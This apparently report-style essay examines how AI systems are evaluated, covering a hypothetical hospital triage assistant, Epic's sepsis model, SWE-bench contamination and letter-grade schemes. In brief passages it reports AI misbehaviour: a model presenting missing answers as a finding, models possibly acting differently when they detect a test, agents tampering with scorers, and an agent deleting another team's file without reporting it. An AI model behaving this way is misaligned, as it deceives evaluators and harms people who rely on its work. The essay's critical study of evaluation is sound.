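A silent trial can't show what nurses do with the advice. For that, the hospitals need a field trial, in which nurses in one or two departments see the markings and observers record how often they accept wrong ones. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) suggests what to look for. In its experiment, 46 physicians each worked through 16 skin cases with help from an AI model, without knowing that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. The help raised their accuracy overall, but it also led them to rely on the model when it was wrong. A vendor who reported only the average accuracy would have left out this false reliance. Researchers can't plant errors in advice about real patients, as they can in an experiment like this, so observers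 in a field trial have to wait for the assistant to make mistakes.

A field trial without a comparison group also can't separate the assistant's effect from other changes. If fewer patients deteriorate in the waiting room than last winter, the reason may be a milder flu season. The hospitals could address this with a randomised comparison, drawing lots to decide which shifts use the assistant and then counting the urgent patients left waiting in both groups.

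Suppose nurses alone leave 3 urgent patients waiting in every 1,000 arrivals, and nurses with the assistant leave 1. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many patients:

*7.84 × (0.003 × 0.997 + 0.001 × 0.999)/(0.003 − 0.001)² ≈ 7,800*

Patients on the same shift share nurses and crowding, so their results aren't independent. With 67 patients per shift and a correlation of 0.01 between their results, the trial needs about 26,000 patients instead of 15,600. Four departments that together see 800 patients a day would reach that number in a month. If the assistant only cuts the rate from 3 to 2.5, the trial would need nearly two years, and by then the vendor would probably have replaced the version being tested.

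Trial results also depend on whom the researchers count. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) assigned users of the Google Health app to AI agents that help people prepare for a doctor's appointment. The main analysis included only participants who had at least one substantive health conversation with their agent, and the study excluded pregnant people and those with known mental health disorders. This is a reasonable way to learn what the agents do for people who use them, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the triage assistant should count every shift that had the assistant, including those when the nurses ignored it.

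After release, the hospitals can monitor the assistant in ordinary use. An assistant at the limit would wrongly mark, on average, about 3.7 patients a month "can wait" in one department. The hospital could decide to investigate whenever it finds nine or more such errors in a month. By chance alone, an assistant at the limit would trigger an investigation about once in six and a half years. The hospital would have a 76% chance of noticing within the first month if the true failure rate tripled, and a 31% chance if it doubled.

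Those figures assume that staff find every error. If they find only one in three, an assistant that fails at three times the permitted rate will appear to be at the limit. The assistant's advice also affects the records used to check it. When it marks a patient "see now" and prompt treatment prevents a crisis, the notes may make it look as if the patient was never in danger, and a reviewer may count a correct alarm as false.

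### When the patients change

A sound test can still mislead a hospital whose patients differ from those in the test. Sensitivity is the share of urgent patients for whom the assistant raises an alarm, and specificity is the share of other patients for whom it doesn't. Suppose both are 90%. Test writers often make half the cases urgent to have enough of them to measure sensitivity. In use, far fewer patients may be urgent.

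| Per 1,000 patients | Half are urgent | 2% are urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients | 500 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 450 | 18 |
| False alarms | 50 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 90% | 16% |
| Urgent patients with no alarm | 50 | 2 |
| Share of patients with no alarm who are urgent | 10% | 0.2% |

With s for sensitivity, c for specificity and p for the share of patients who are urgent, the share of alarms that are correct is:

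*sp/(sp + (1 − c)(1 − p))*

The assistant is equally good in both columns, but in the second, a nurse who answers an alarm will usually find nothing wrong. After a few weeks, nurses may stop answering. The figure for patients without an alarm, however, looks far better in the second column. A vendor could truthfully advertise whichever figure looked better, so a regulator should ask for sensitivity and specificity, then calculate both figures using the hospital's own share of urgent patients.

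The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from place to place, but evidence from a widely used hospital product shows that they may not.

### Epic's sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to hospitals, released a model for predicting sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model is a narrow statistical one that gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100. Researchers usually judge such scores by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

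In its fact sheet, Epic put the figure for its sepsis prediction model between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, researchers in Michigan checked nearly 40,000 hospital stays and got 0.63, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The two sides had counted different things, so the problem of defining the outcome arose again, this time in a product already in use. One of the researchers said in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning.

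Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports scores from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across outside studies. Malcom reported in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, although these hospitals had the most use for it.

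Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. Each hospital trains it on its own past patients, and according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the training uses a clinical definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems after the new version went live. The old version kept running in the background, so the study could compare the two on the same patients.

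| Health system | AUROC | Encounters with sepsis | Alarms among patients without sepsis | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 6.4% | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 3.5% | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 4% | 20% |

Epic's internal tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time outside testing supported the developer's figures, and two of the four systems had better results than Epic had reported. The old version scored lower, at 0.65 to 0.84. Much of the agreement is probably because Epic and the outside researchers now used the same definition of sepsis and each hospital had fitted the model to its own patients.

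The last two columns apply to an alarm threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases. Most alarms were false at every hospital, as the base-rate calculation would predict for a condition this rare. Michigan had more than twice MetroHealth's rate of sepsis but a lower share of correct alarms, because the model had lower specificity there, meaning it raised alarms for a larger share of patients without sepsis. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also differed, from a score of 14 at Michigan to 35 at MetroHealth, so Michigan would have missed more cases if it had used MetroHealth's threshold.

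Following Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet. This removed between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases from the analysis, depending on the site. That may be acceptable for a ward, but the excluded patients are the ones a triage nurse sees. Wong and colleagues also measured predictions, and only a randomised comparison would show whether the alarms save lives.

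Epic told the journalist Vaidya that its guidance to customers already recommends local validation, so the company and its critics now agree on the main lesson. Practice is changing more slowly, and by Epic's count more than 100 organisations were still using the original model as of August 2025.

### A test that predicted later experiments

Engineers at Meta wanted to know whether a change to an AI assistant would make people use it more. The reliable method is to give some users the new version and others the old one for seven days, but Meta can run only a limited number of these experiments. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) asked whether a test without users could predict their results.

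Their test consists of 4,832 fixed excerpts from conversations. The new version writes the next reply in each, and a classifier estimates how likely the user would be to return within six hours. A formula fitted to earlier experiments then converts the difference between the new and old versions' scores into an expected change in use. The researchers fixed this procedure before applying it to eight later experiments containing 113 comparisons.

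The engineers scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of predicted effects that were real with the share of real effects that the test predicted. The procedure reached 81.1% and never predicted a change in the wrong direction. The classifier's raw score, without the formula, reached 34.3% and got the direction wrong 31 times. The raw score became useful only after the engineers calibrated it against real outcomes, which has never been done for most benchmarks.

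The test agreed best with the experiments when one version was clearly more capable than the other, and less well when the two were closely matched, which is when a buyer most needs help. Li and colleagues made their predictions in advance but settled their plan of analysis only after they knew the outcomes. The experiments also measured use, which can rise for bad reasons. For example, a user who gets a wrong answer may come back within six hours to ask again.

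The triage vendor could do something similar by recording each version's score on the written cases and its failure rate in a silent trial. After enough versions, the regulator could see whether the scores predict the failure rates. But at four releases a year, the vendor would need 28 years to collect 113 comparisons, so several vendors would have to pool their results.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) proposes making this kind of prediction the standard for ranking AI agents. A leaderboard would be judged by how closely agents' ranks on the test match their ranks on new cases. The easiest version of this check is to split one benchmark in two and see whether both halves rank the agents alike. Because the halves have the same origin, agreement is only weak evidence for the leaderboard, but disagreement is strong evidence against it.

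### Equal on benchmarks, unequal at work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single index. In 2026 it also began grading models on work its own staff do, holding them to the same standard as employees. In the first round, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

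The results of that October round matched the index well. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an index score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that both models met 65% of the items on the graders' checklists for Epoch's work.

In November, index scores no longer matched results on the work tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the two companies' newer models, which again led the index with roughly equal scores. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points behind Fable 5.2. An employer relying on the index would have seen no reason to prefer either model.

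Some of the 17-point gap may be due to chance. If the gap between two models typically varies by 20 points from task to task, an average over 11 tasks has a margin of error of about ±13 points. Epoch's staff also chose the tasks and graded the results, so another office might find a different gap. Together, the two rounds suggest that a benchmark index sometimes predicts performance at work, but that nobody can tell in advance when it will.

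None of the six models in the November round met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Hong and colleagues had warned in October that a score of 65% did not mean 65% of the job was done, since Epoch would have rejected or revised all of that work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra planned a small experiment and set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models it was testing. A benchmark with a single correct answer per question would probably miss this kind of error.

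Tests on paid work show the same gap between exam results and finished jobs, along with rapid progress. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, and human judges decide whether a client would accept the results. When the index came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), models traded in live prediction markets for 57 days. One group ended with losses between 16.0% and 30.8%, and the researchers say standard benchmarks don't reveal the differences between the models. The trial was short and covered only one set of markets, and a longer one might rank the models differently.

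### Testing the product people get

Sometimes a score fails to predict performance because the evaluator tested something other than the product. Evaluators run most benchmarks through a model's API, the connection programmers use, while the public uses a chatbot on a website. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions from nine benchmarks by both routes to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, asking each question five times.

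Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through the chatbots, and repeated answers agreed slightly more often. For ChatGPT, the difference was about as large as that between two successive versions of the model. Wang and colleagues could not reliably reproduce the chatbots' behaviour by changing the API's instructions and settings. They also couldn't confirm that both routes led to exactly the same model, because companies seldom disclose this. They therefore measured the whole difference between two products, whatever its cause, which is the figure a chatbot's buyer needs.

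Safeguards can affect results more than the route a person uses to reach the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports two scores for Claude Fable 5 on the science test GPQA-Diamond. The model scored 93.18% when a second model answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Both scores are correct, but a chemistry teacher without the second model would be using the product that scored 55.56%.

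Published scores may also come from settings that customers can't buy. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that OpenAI changed several figures on its GPT-6 Astra announcement page after announcing the model in September 2026. The score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a cybersecurity test rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI said the higher score came from a level of reasoning not commercially available for that model, and that it was looking into restoring the lower score.

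For the invented triage assistant, evaluators can fix this by entering the cases through the same screen the nurses use, with the hospital's own settings, and scoring a missing answer by the effect it would have at the hospital.

### Effects beyond the task

Even an accurate assistant can change a hospital in ways that counting its wrong markings would not reveal. New nurses might never learn to triage without it, or patients might find out which complaints get them seen first. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) calls such longer-term consequences of a system's use second-order effects. Benchmarks measure only first-order effects, which are the system's immediate outputs.

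They propose that evaluators begin with the people affected and write down what the system is supposed to improve, how, and what would have happened without it. Red teams would then look for ways it can fail, and field tests would measure how common those failures are in regular use. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) makes a similar case using 28 examples where benchmark performance did not establish usefulness, and proposes tracking what happens to users over time. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) would measure how models behave over long conversations and eventually connect that behaviour with effects on people. It argues that equally capable models can affect users differently.

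These proposals address the right questions, but most of the work of connecting tests to outcomes has yet to be done. Testing with simulated users is a cheaper substitute for tracking outcomes in real use. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) tested ten models in 12,000 conversations with simulated patients and found that the weakest models mishandled triage and reported clinical actions they had never carried out. A regulator could use such a test to reject a bad product early, but would need evidence that the simulated patients behave like real ones before using it to approve a good product.

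### Why a good score goes out of date

A test score that once predicted performance can stop doing so. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a programming test of 500 problems drawn from real bugs in open-source software. A model receives a description of a bug and writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI released this version of SWE-bench in August 2024 after three experts had reviewed each candidate problem, and for a time companies reported their scores on it in almost every major model launch.

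On 23 February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that many problems were faulty. Engineers audited 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model had not solved consistently, and found serious defects in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name not given in the problem description, so a programmer who fixed the fault but chose another name would fail.

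The auditors picked problems that a model had struggled with, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole test. In the audited set, 59.4% is about 82 problems, out of 500 in the full test. A model that solved all the problems except those 82 would score about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, which left very little room for legitimate improvement.

The second reason is contamination. The problems and their solutions are public, and AI companies train models on public software. OpenAI used one model to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to check what they had memorized. All three could reproduce original corrections or exact details of problem descriptions. Google's model did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification number.

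The two defects make each other worse. A model trained on the original fix can reproduce the function name that the hidden tests require, so it can pass a faulty problem that a better programmer would fail. OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its staff had considered almost impossible. Rising scores therefore became less useful to buyers as a measure of skill, because they increasingly reflected what was in the models' training data.

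OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that test too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken and withdraws OpenAI's recommendation. Models did become better at programming during this period, but neither test could show by how much.

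Developers can also inflate a test score without seeing the answers, by using the test to choose between versions. Suppose the triage vendor tries 20 sets of instructions on the same 500 cases, and each set has a true accuracy of 90%. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will on average score about 92.5%. The vendor ships that version and reports its score, but the version is still 90% accurate in use. Hong and colleagues compare training a model to a benchmark with coaching a pupil for one exam.

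Another cause of decay is that a system may behave differently when its input looks like a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, had software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test lasted. An AI model may learn to do something similar without anyone programming it to, because training exposes it to large numbers of exam questions and artificial scenarios. It may learn to respond to signs of a test, such as a tidy note with every vital sign filled in. An assistant could then be more cautious with such notes than with the messy ones that nurses write.

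This matters most for tests of safety and honesty, because a model can more easily change how careful it is than how much it knows. Evaluators sometimes check a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The regulator could instead compare how the triage assistant handles written cases and real patients. If the assistant marks 45% of written cases "can wait" but 60% of real patients with the same range of conditions, the written cases are a poor guide to its behaviour in use, whatever the reason. A silent trial avoids this problem because it uses real patients' notes, which contain no signs of a test.

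An update can raise or lower an AI system's score, making the earlier result obsolete immediately. Between October and November 2026, Anthropic moved from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, and the Claude score on Epoch's work tasks rose from 65% to 82%. OpenAI moved from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, and its score stayed at 65%. A buyer still relying on the October results after these updates would have wrongly thought the two companies were equal for this work.

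### Keeping a score current

Each remedy for these problems costs money and leaves a gap.

| Remedy | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private test items | Experts have to write the cases and keep them secret | Outsiders can't check the cases for faults |
| Refreshed tests | Somebody has to write new cases every year | New cases may be easier or harder than the old ones |
| Expiry dates | Vendors pay for retesting even if nothing has changed | An update can spoil a score long before the date |
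| Retesting after updates | Each release has to wait for results | A supplier may change the model without telling anyone |
| Incident data | Staff have to find, report and investigate errors | Many errors go unreported |

OpenAI favours private tests written by professionals and graded by trained reviewers, which it describes as resource-intensive but increasingly necessary. Secrecy would have prevented the contamination of SWE-bench Verified, but it would also have made the faulty problems harder to find, because outsiders could not have examined them. A regulator could get some of the benefits of both secrecy and openness by keeping the current year's cases secret and publishing last year's. Secrecy also weakens with use, because a company that runs its model on its own servers receives every question during the test.

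A regulator that publishes its old test cases has to write new ones, and it then needs a way to compare scores across the two sets. The usual method is to run the same systems on both. If last year's assistant scored 90% on the old cases and scores 84% on the new ones, the new set is about 6 points harder, and the regulator can allow for that when it tests this year's version. This works only if the old cases haven't leaked. If they have, the 90% is too high, and the new set will look harder than it is.

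An approval can easily include an expiry date, such as the 12-month limit in the triage claim, but the right length is hard to choose. SWE-bench Pro went from difficult to nearly exhausted in eight months, so the test may need an expiry date as much as the product does. A short period also favours large vendors, who can spread the cost of frequent retesting over more sales.

A hospital can have every update retested without repeating everything. The vendor can run the new version on the same 500 cases within hours and list the markings that changed, which the overall score can hide. If an update corrects 20 markings and introduces 20 new errors, accuracy stays at 90%, but nurses who had learned where the old version went wrong will look for errors in the wrong places. A hospital could accept an update at once if almost no markings changed, and ask for a new silent trial if many did. To do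 this, it has to know when the model has been updated. If the vendor rents its model from an AI company, the contract should guarantee a fixed version or notice of any change. The hospital can also run the same few dozen cases every night and investigate if the answers change.

Incident reports can uncover failures that no test writer imagined, and each one can become a new test case. But they are poor evidence of how often a system fails. Even where the law requires reports, five in a year might mean five errors or fifty, and a hospital where staff report errors diligently will look worse than one where they keep quiet. Triage errors are especially easy to miss, because a patient the assistant wrongly told to wait may go home, become seriously ill and turn up at a different hospital. To estimate the true error rate, the hospitals would have to follow up a random sample of the patients marked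 "can wait", whether or not anyone complained.

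## Combining several results into one level

By this stage the regulator might have a dozen results for the hypothetical triage assistant, including its rate of wrong "can wait" markings, its "unsure" score and its performance on reworded notes, but a hospital manager would like a single letter grade. To produce it, somebody has to put the results on a common scale, give each one a weight, decide whether strength in one respect may offset weakness in another, and set the boundaries between grades.

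### How the formula picks the winner

Two invented assistants, A and B, are tested for accuracy, robustness and fairness. Accuracy is the share of 500 written cases that an assistant answers correctly. Robustness is the share of 100 reworded notes to which it gives the same marking as the original. Fairness is the share of 100 pairs of notes, identical except for the patient's sex or first language, in which it gives both patients the same marking.

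| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95 | 82 |
| Robustness | 60 | 80 |
| Fairness | 85 | 82 |
| Average with weights ½, ¼, ¼ | 83.75 | 81.5 |
| Average with equal weights | 80 | 81.3 |
| Weakest score | 60 | 80 |

On the same test results, A scores higher under the first formula and B under the other two. A leads whenever accuracy gets more than about 40% of the weight and robustness and fairness split the rest equally. A regulator who sets the weights after seeing the results is therefore choosing which product scores higher.

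Weights determine how much of a gain on one measure makes up for a loss on another. If accuracy has a weight of ½ and robustness a weight of ¼, one extra point of accuracy makes up for two lost points of robustness. Whether that trade is fair depends on what each kind of error does to patients and how much people mind, which is partly a question of values.

An average lets strengths make up for a weakness, however bad. Using only the weakest score prevents this but ignores the other scores, so a system scoring 80, 80 and 80 beats one scoring 100, 100 and 79. The geometric mean falls between the two methods. For three equally weighted scores, it is the cube root of their product, and a low score reduces it more than it reduces an ordinary average. The geometric mean puts B ahead by 2.8 points, compared with 1.3 for the ordinary average.

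The choice of scale can also change which product ranks first. All three scores are percentages, but a point of accuracy may be much harder to gain than a point of robustness. A common remedy is to rescale each test so that the worst product on the market gets 0 and the best gets 100. Suppose products range from 80 to 100 on accuracy, 50 to 90 on robustness and 75 to 95 on fairness. A's scores become 75, 25 and 50, and B's become 10, 75 and 35. With equal weights, A now leads B by an average of 50 to 40.

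Then a third vendor enters the market with a product that no hospital would buy. Its accuracy is 40 and its other scores are ordinary. The accuracy scale now extends to 40, and that change alone moves B ahead of A, by 60 to 55.6. The regulator can avoid this by fixing the ends of each scale in advance.

### Carrying the error into the total

If the errors in the three test scores are independent, the standard error of their weighted total is:

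*√(w₁²SE₁² + w₂²SE₂² + w₃²SE₃²)*

The standard errors of A's three scores are about 1.0, 4.9 and 3.6 points. With weights of ½, ¼ and ¼, its total of 83.75 has a standard error of 1.6, so the regulator should report it as 83.75 ± 3.1. If the two vendors used separate cases, A's lead of 2.25 points has a margin of ±4.5. With equal weights, B's lead of 1.3 has a margin of ±5.5, so either lead could easily be due to chance. B's 20-point lead on the weakest score has a margin of about ±12, so it's the only one of the three leads that is larger than its margin.

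With grade cut-offs, a small error in the total score can change a system's letter grade. For example, if the top grade starts at 85, a system with a true total of 83.75 will reach it in about 22% of tests.

Using the weakest score as the overall level tends to underrate a system, because the lowest of several noisy results is usually too low. If a system's true score is 80 on three tests, each with a standard error of 4, its lowest result will average 76.6. Adding more such tests lowers this average further, so a product can look worse than its competitors because it was tested more thoroughly.

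### Where one grade ends and the next begins

MLCommons, an association that develops AI benchmarks, publishes chatbot grades from Poor to Excellent. Its AILuminate test sends a chatbot prompts meant to draw out harmful answers in 12 categories, from defamation to indiscriminate weapons. A group of AI models then marks each answer as violating the rules or not. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how the share of violating answers becomes a grade. Most of the cut-offs between grades depend on a reference score. MLCommons finds the two best-scoring models among those that are small and relatively open, and uses the worse of their scores as the reference. The last column assumes a reference of 2%.

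| Grade | Rule | Violating answers |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of answers | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate | Up to 1% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate | Between 1% and 3% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times | From 3% to just under 6% |
| Poor | At least 3 times | 6% or more |

If better small models bring the reference down to 1%, a chatbot that still violates the rules in 2% of its answers drops from Good to Fair. This gives developers a reason to keep improving their chatbots, as Ghosh and colleagues intend. But a buyer can't tell from the word "Good" alone how often a chatbot violates the rules, and also has to know what year it was rated.

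The overall grade pools all the answers, so a violation about defamation counts as much as one about weapons. Suppose each category had 1,000 prompts, and a chatbot gave violating answers to 100 of the weapons prompts and to no others. Its overall rate would be 0.83%, which would earn a grade of Very Good, although it failed one weapons prompt in ten. MLCommons also publishes a grade for each category, where a buyer would see the problem.

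The AI graders seldom let a bad answer through, but they wrongly flag many good ones. Ghosh and colleagues say that the resulting error band can span several grades. Comparing a product with a reference removes only some of this error, although they expect it to remove much of it because the same graders mark both systems. If the graders catch every bad answer and wrongly flag 2% of good ones, a chatbot that gives bad answers 0.5% of the time would appear to do so 2.5% of the time, and a reference with a true rate of 2% would appear to have a rate of 4%. The chatbot's ratio to the reference would rise from 0.25 to 0.63, and its grade would fall from Very Good to Good. A chatbot with a true rate of 7% would improve from Poor to Fair. False flags move every product's ratio towards 1, which makes the worst products look better than they are.

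Human raters check a small share of the graders' decisions, so MLCommons has some evidence of how accurate those decisions are. It has less evidence of how chatbots behave in real use, because contractors wrote the prompts and each conversation is a single exchange. An expert attacker would get far more violations than the test does. The test also doesn't cover what chatbots do after release, so it can't show that a chatbot rated Very Good does less harm than one rated Fair.

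Even a simple rounding rule can determine a company's overall grade. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on their safety practices, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew, deciding for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute converted the letters to numbers (A is 4.0, B is 3.0), averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six areas with equal weight. It then converted the result back to a letter, mostly rounding down. The last column shows the grade each company would have received if the institute had rounded to the nearest letter on the same scale.

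| Company | Score | Grade on the scorecard | Nearest letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D− |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Three companies fail if scores are rounded down, but only one fails if they are rounded to the nearest letter grade. The widely reported result that no company scored above a C+ also depends on rounding down. The institute seems to have used both rules for OpenAI, whose score of 2.28 is a C on the scorecard and a C+ in the text.

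The experts' individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell whether 2.28 reflects agreement or a wide split. The evidence is mostly what companies choose to publish, plus survey answers from five of the nine companies, and the institute can't verify it. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly points out that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in production. A hospital could use the index to decide what to ask a supplier, but could hardly rely on it to approve a triage assistant.

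### What an average can hide

In the same index, Anthropic gets a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for preventing catastrophe from much more capable AI. If the institute judged each company by its weakest area, Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+, Google DeepMind would get a D, and the other six would fail.

The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, lists the results of 17 benchmarks separately instead of combining them into an overall grade. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores their work. Its score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that scores range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8%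 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

An agent that cheats once in 25 runs in every scenario has the same 4% average as one that cheats every time in one scenario and never in the other 24. An employer whose work resembles that one scenario needs the separate results, which Gray Swan reports by test environment. Cheating also varies in severity. In one run, an agent asked to free up space deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

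Gray Swan repeats each test variant five times and publishes a margin of error. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Its exact rank among the leading models is therefore uncertain, but chance couldn't explain the gap between 4.1% and 62.8%.

The cheating rate also depends on what testers count as cheating. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) gave the earlier GPT-6 Astra access to a chess program and told it that the test measured its ability to play chess. The model used the program in all 20 runs. When Hoang added that "own ability" meant the model's own knowledge and reasoning, it used the program in none of five runs. Strict and lenient evaluators would disagree about whether the first result was cheating or the fault of the instructions.

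Combining all 17 benchmarks would be harder still, because they lack a common scale. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% is a share of runs, while its 1.4% for chemical weapons is the chance that a single attempt to get past its safeguards succeeds. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts at that rate would have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. Averaging the two figures would therefore measure neither risk. Rankings also change from one benchmark to another. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in material an agent reads, according to Faisal, so a buyer who wanted an agent to handle email from strangers might prefer one of them.

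Gray Swan keeps its test items private to prevent leaks. It pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which is a reason for someone else to reproduce the results. An employer would also need to check whether agents with low cheating rates in the 25 scenarios behave equally well in its own offices.

### Grades for paperwork and opinions

Some labels grade what a company has done and written down. The German electrical engineering association VDE (2022) modelled its AI trust label on the A to G energy labels of household appliances. *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) applies that scale to transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. It divides each of these into criteria, and each criterion into questions with graded answers. One question is whether the maker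 has documented where its data came from. Structured datasheets with full details earn an A, and no documentation earns a G.

An assessor gives an A no points, a B one point and so on. The assessor averages the answers within each criterion and rounds, then averages the criteria and rounds again. A half rounds to the worse letter. Suppose fairness had two criteria with two questions each, and a product got an A and a B on the first and two As on the second. The criteria round to B and A, so fairness gets a B. A single average of all four answers would have been 0.25, which rounds to an A.

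A few questions override the average. A G on an essential question gives the whole criterion a G. This sets a minimum requirement and stops a maker from hiding a serious gap. An A on certain other questions gives the whole criterion an A, even if the remaining answers are poor, as long as no essential question got a G. This second rule could help a maker hide a serious gap.

The buyer sees five letters and no total. The letters don't reflect how dangerous the product is, so a triage assistant and a music recommender with the same paperwork would get the same letters. Hauschke and Hildebrandt set no minimum grade, but they note that a government or buyer may set one. They also let the maker of a component grade it, and the company that builds the component into a product can reuse that grade without checking it again. This saves work, but a component may behave differently inside another system.

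The energy label is a doubtful model for VDE's letter grades. A laboratory can measure a refrigerator's electricity use, and the letter only makes that number easier to read, whereas VDE's letters come from judgements about documents and procedures. Good procedures may well produce better systems, but checking this requires comparing the letters with failures in use. Casadomo (2024) reports that the standards arm of the engineers' association IEEE has since launched a joint specification that draws on VDE's scheme to grade AI systems on six principles, also without a simple pass or fail.

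The software company Collibra offers an AI trust score that combines signals such as the completeness of an AI system's documentation, its stage of development, the quality of the linked data and its risk class into a single number. The customer's administrators set the weights and the cut-offs between low, medium and high trust. In its description of the product, Collibra mentions no test of the system's answers and no comparison of scores with later failures.

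If the triage vendor filled in three missing fields, the score could rise while each patient still got the same marking as before. Two hospitals that chose different weights could give the same assistant different levels. The product may help a company see which of its AI projects have unfinished paperwork, but it doesn't measure whether anyone should rely on them.

An older commercial score did involve testing. The company CognitiveScale offered it in 2019 and called it "FICO-like", after the American credit score. According to AIwire's *Attacking the AI Trust Gap*, the software fed slightly altered data to a model hundreds of thousands of times and scored its fairness, explainability and robustness, among other things. Somebody would have to name the outcome that such a composite should predict before anyone could check it the way lenders check a credit score against whether borrowers repay.

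"Trust score" can also refer to a measure of users' opinions. *AI Trust Score* (Wang and Moulden, 2021) describes a Microsoft metric based on office workers' responses to statements about a feature, such as whether it helps them work efficiently. Like NIST's 2021 proposal, the metric concerns trust, so a badly built feature that people enjoyed could score well.

Any of these formulas may change. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, planned to introduce a new scoring model for its RiskRubric ratings in 2026 and to extend the ratings from AI models to agents that year. A new formula can change a product's rating even if the product stays the same, so the formula's version needs to appear beside the rating.

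### How grades change behaviour

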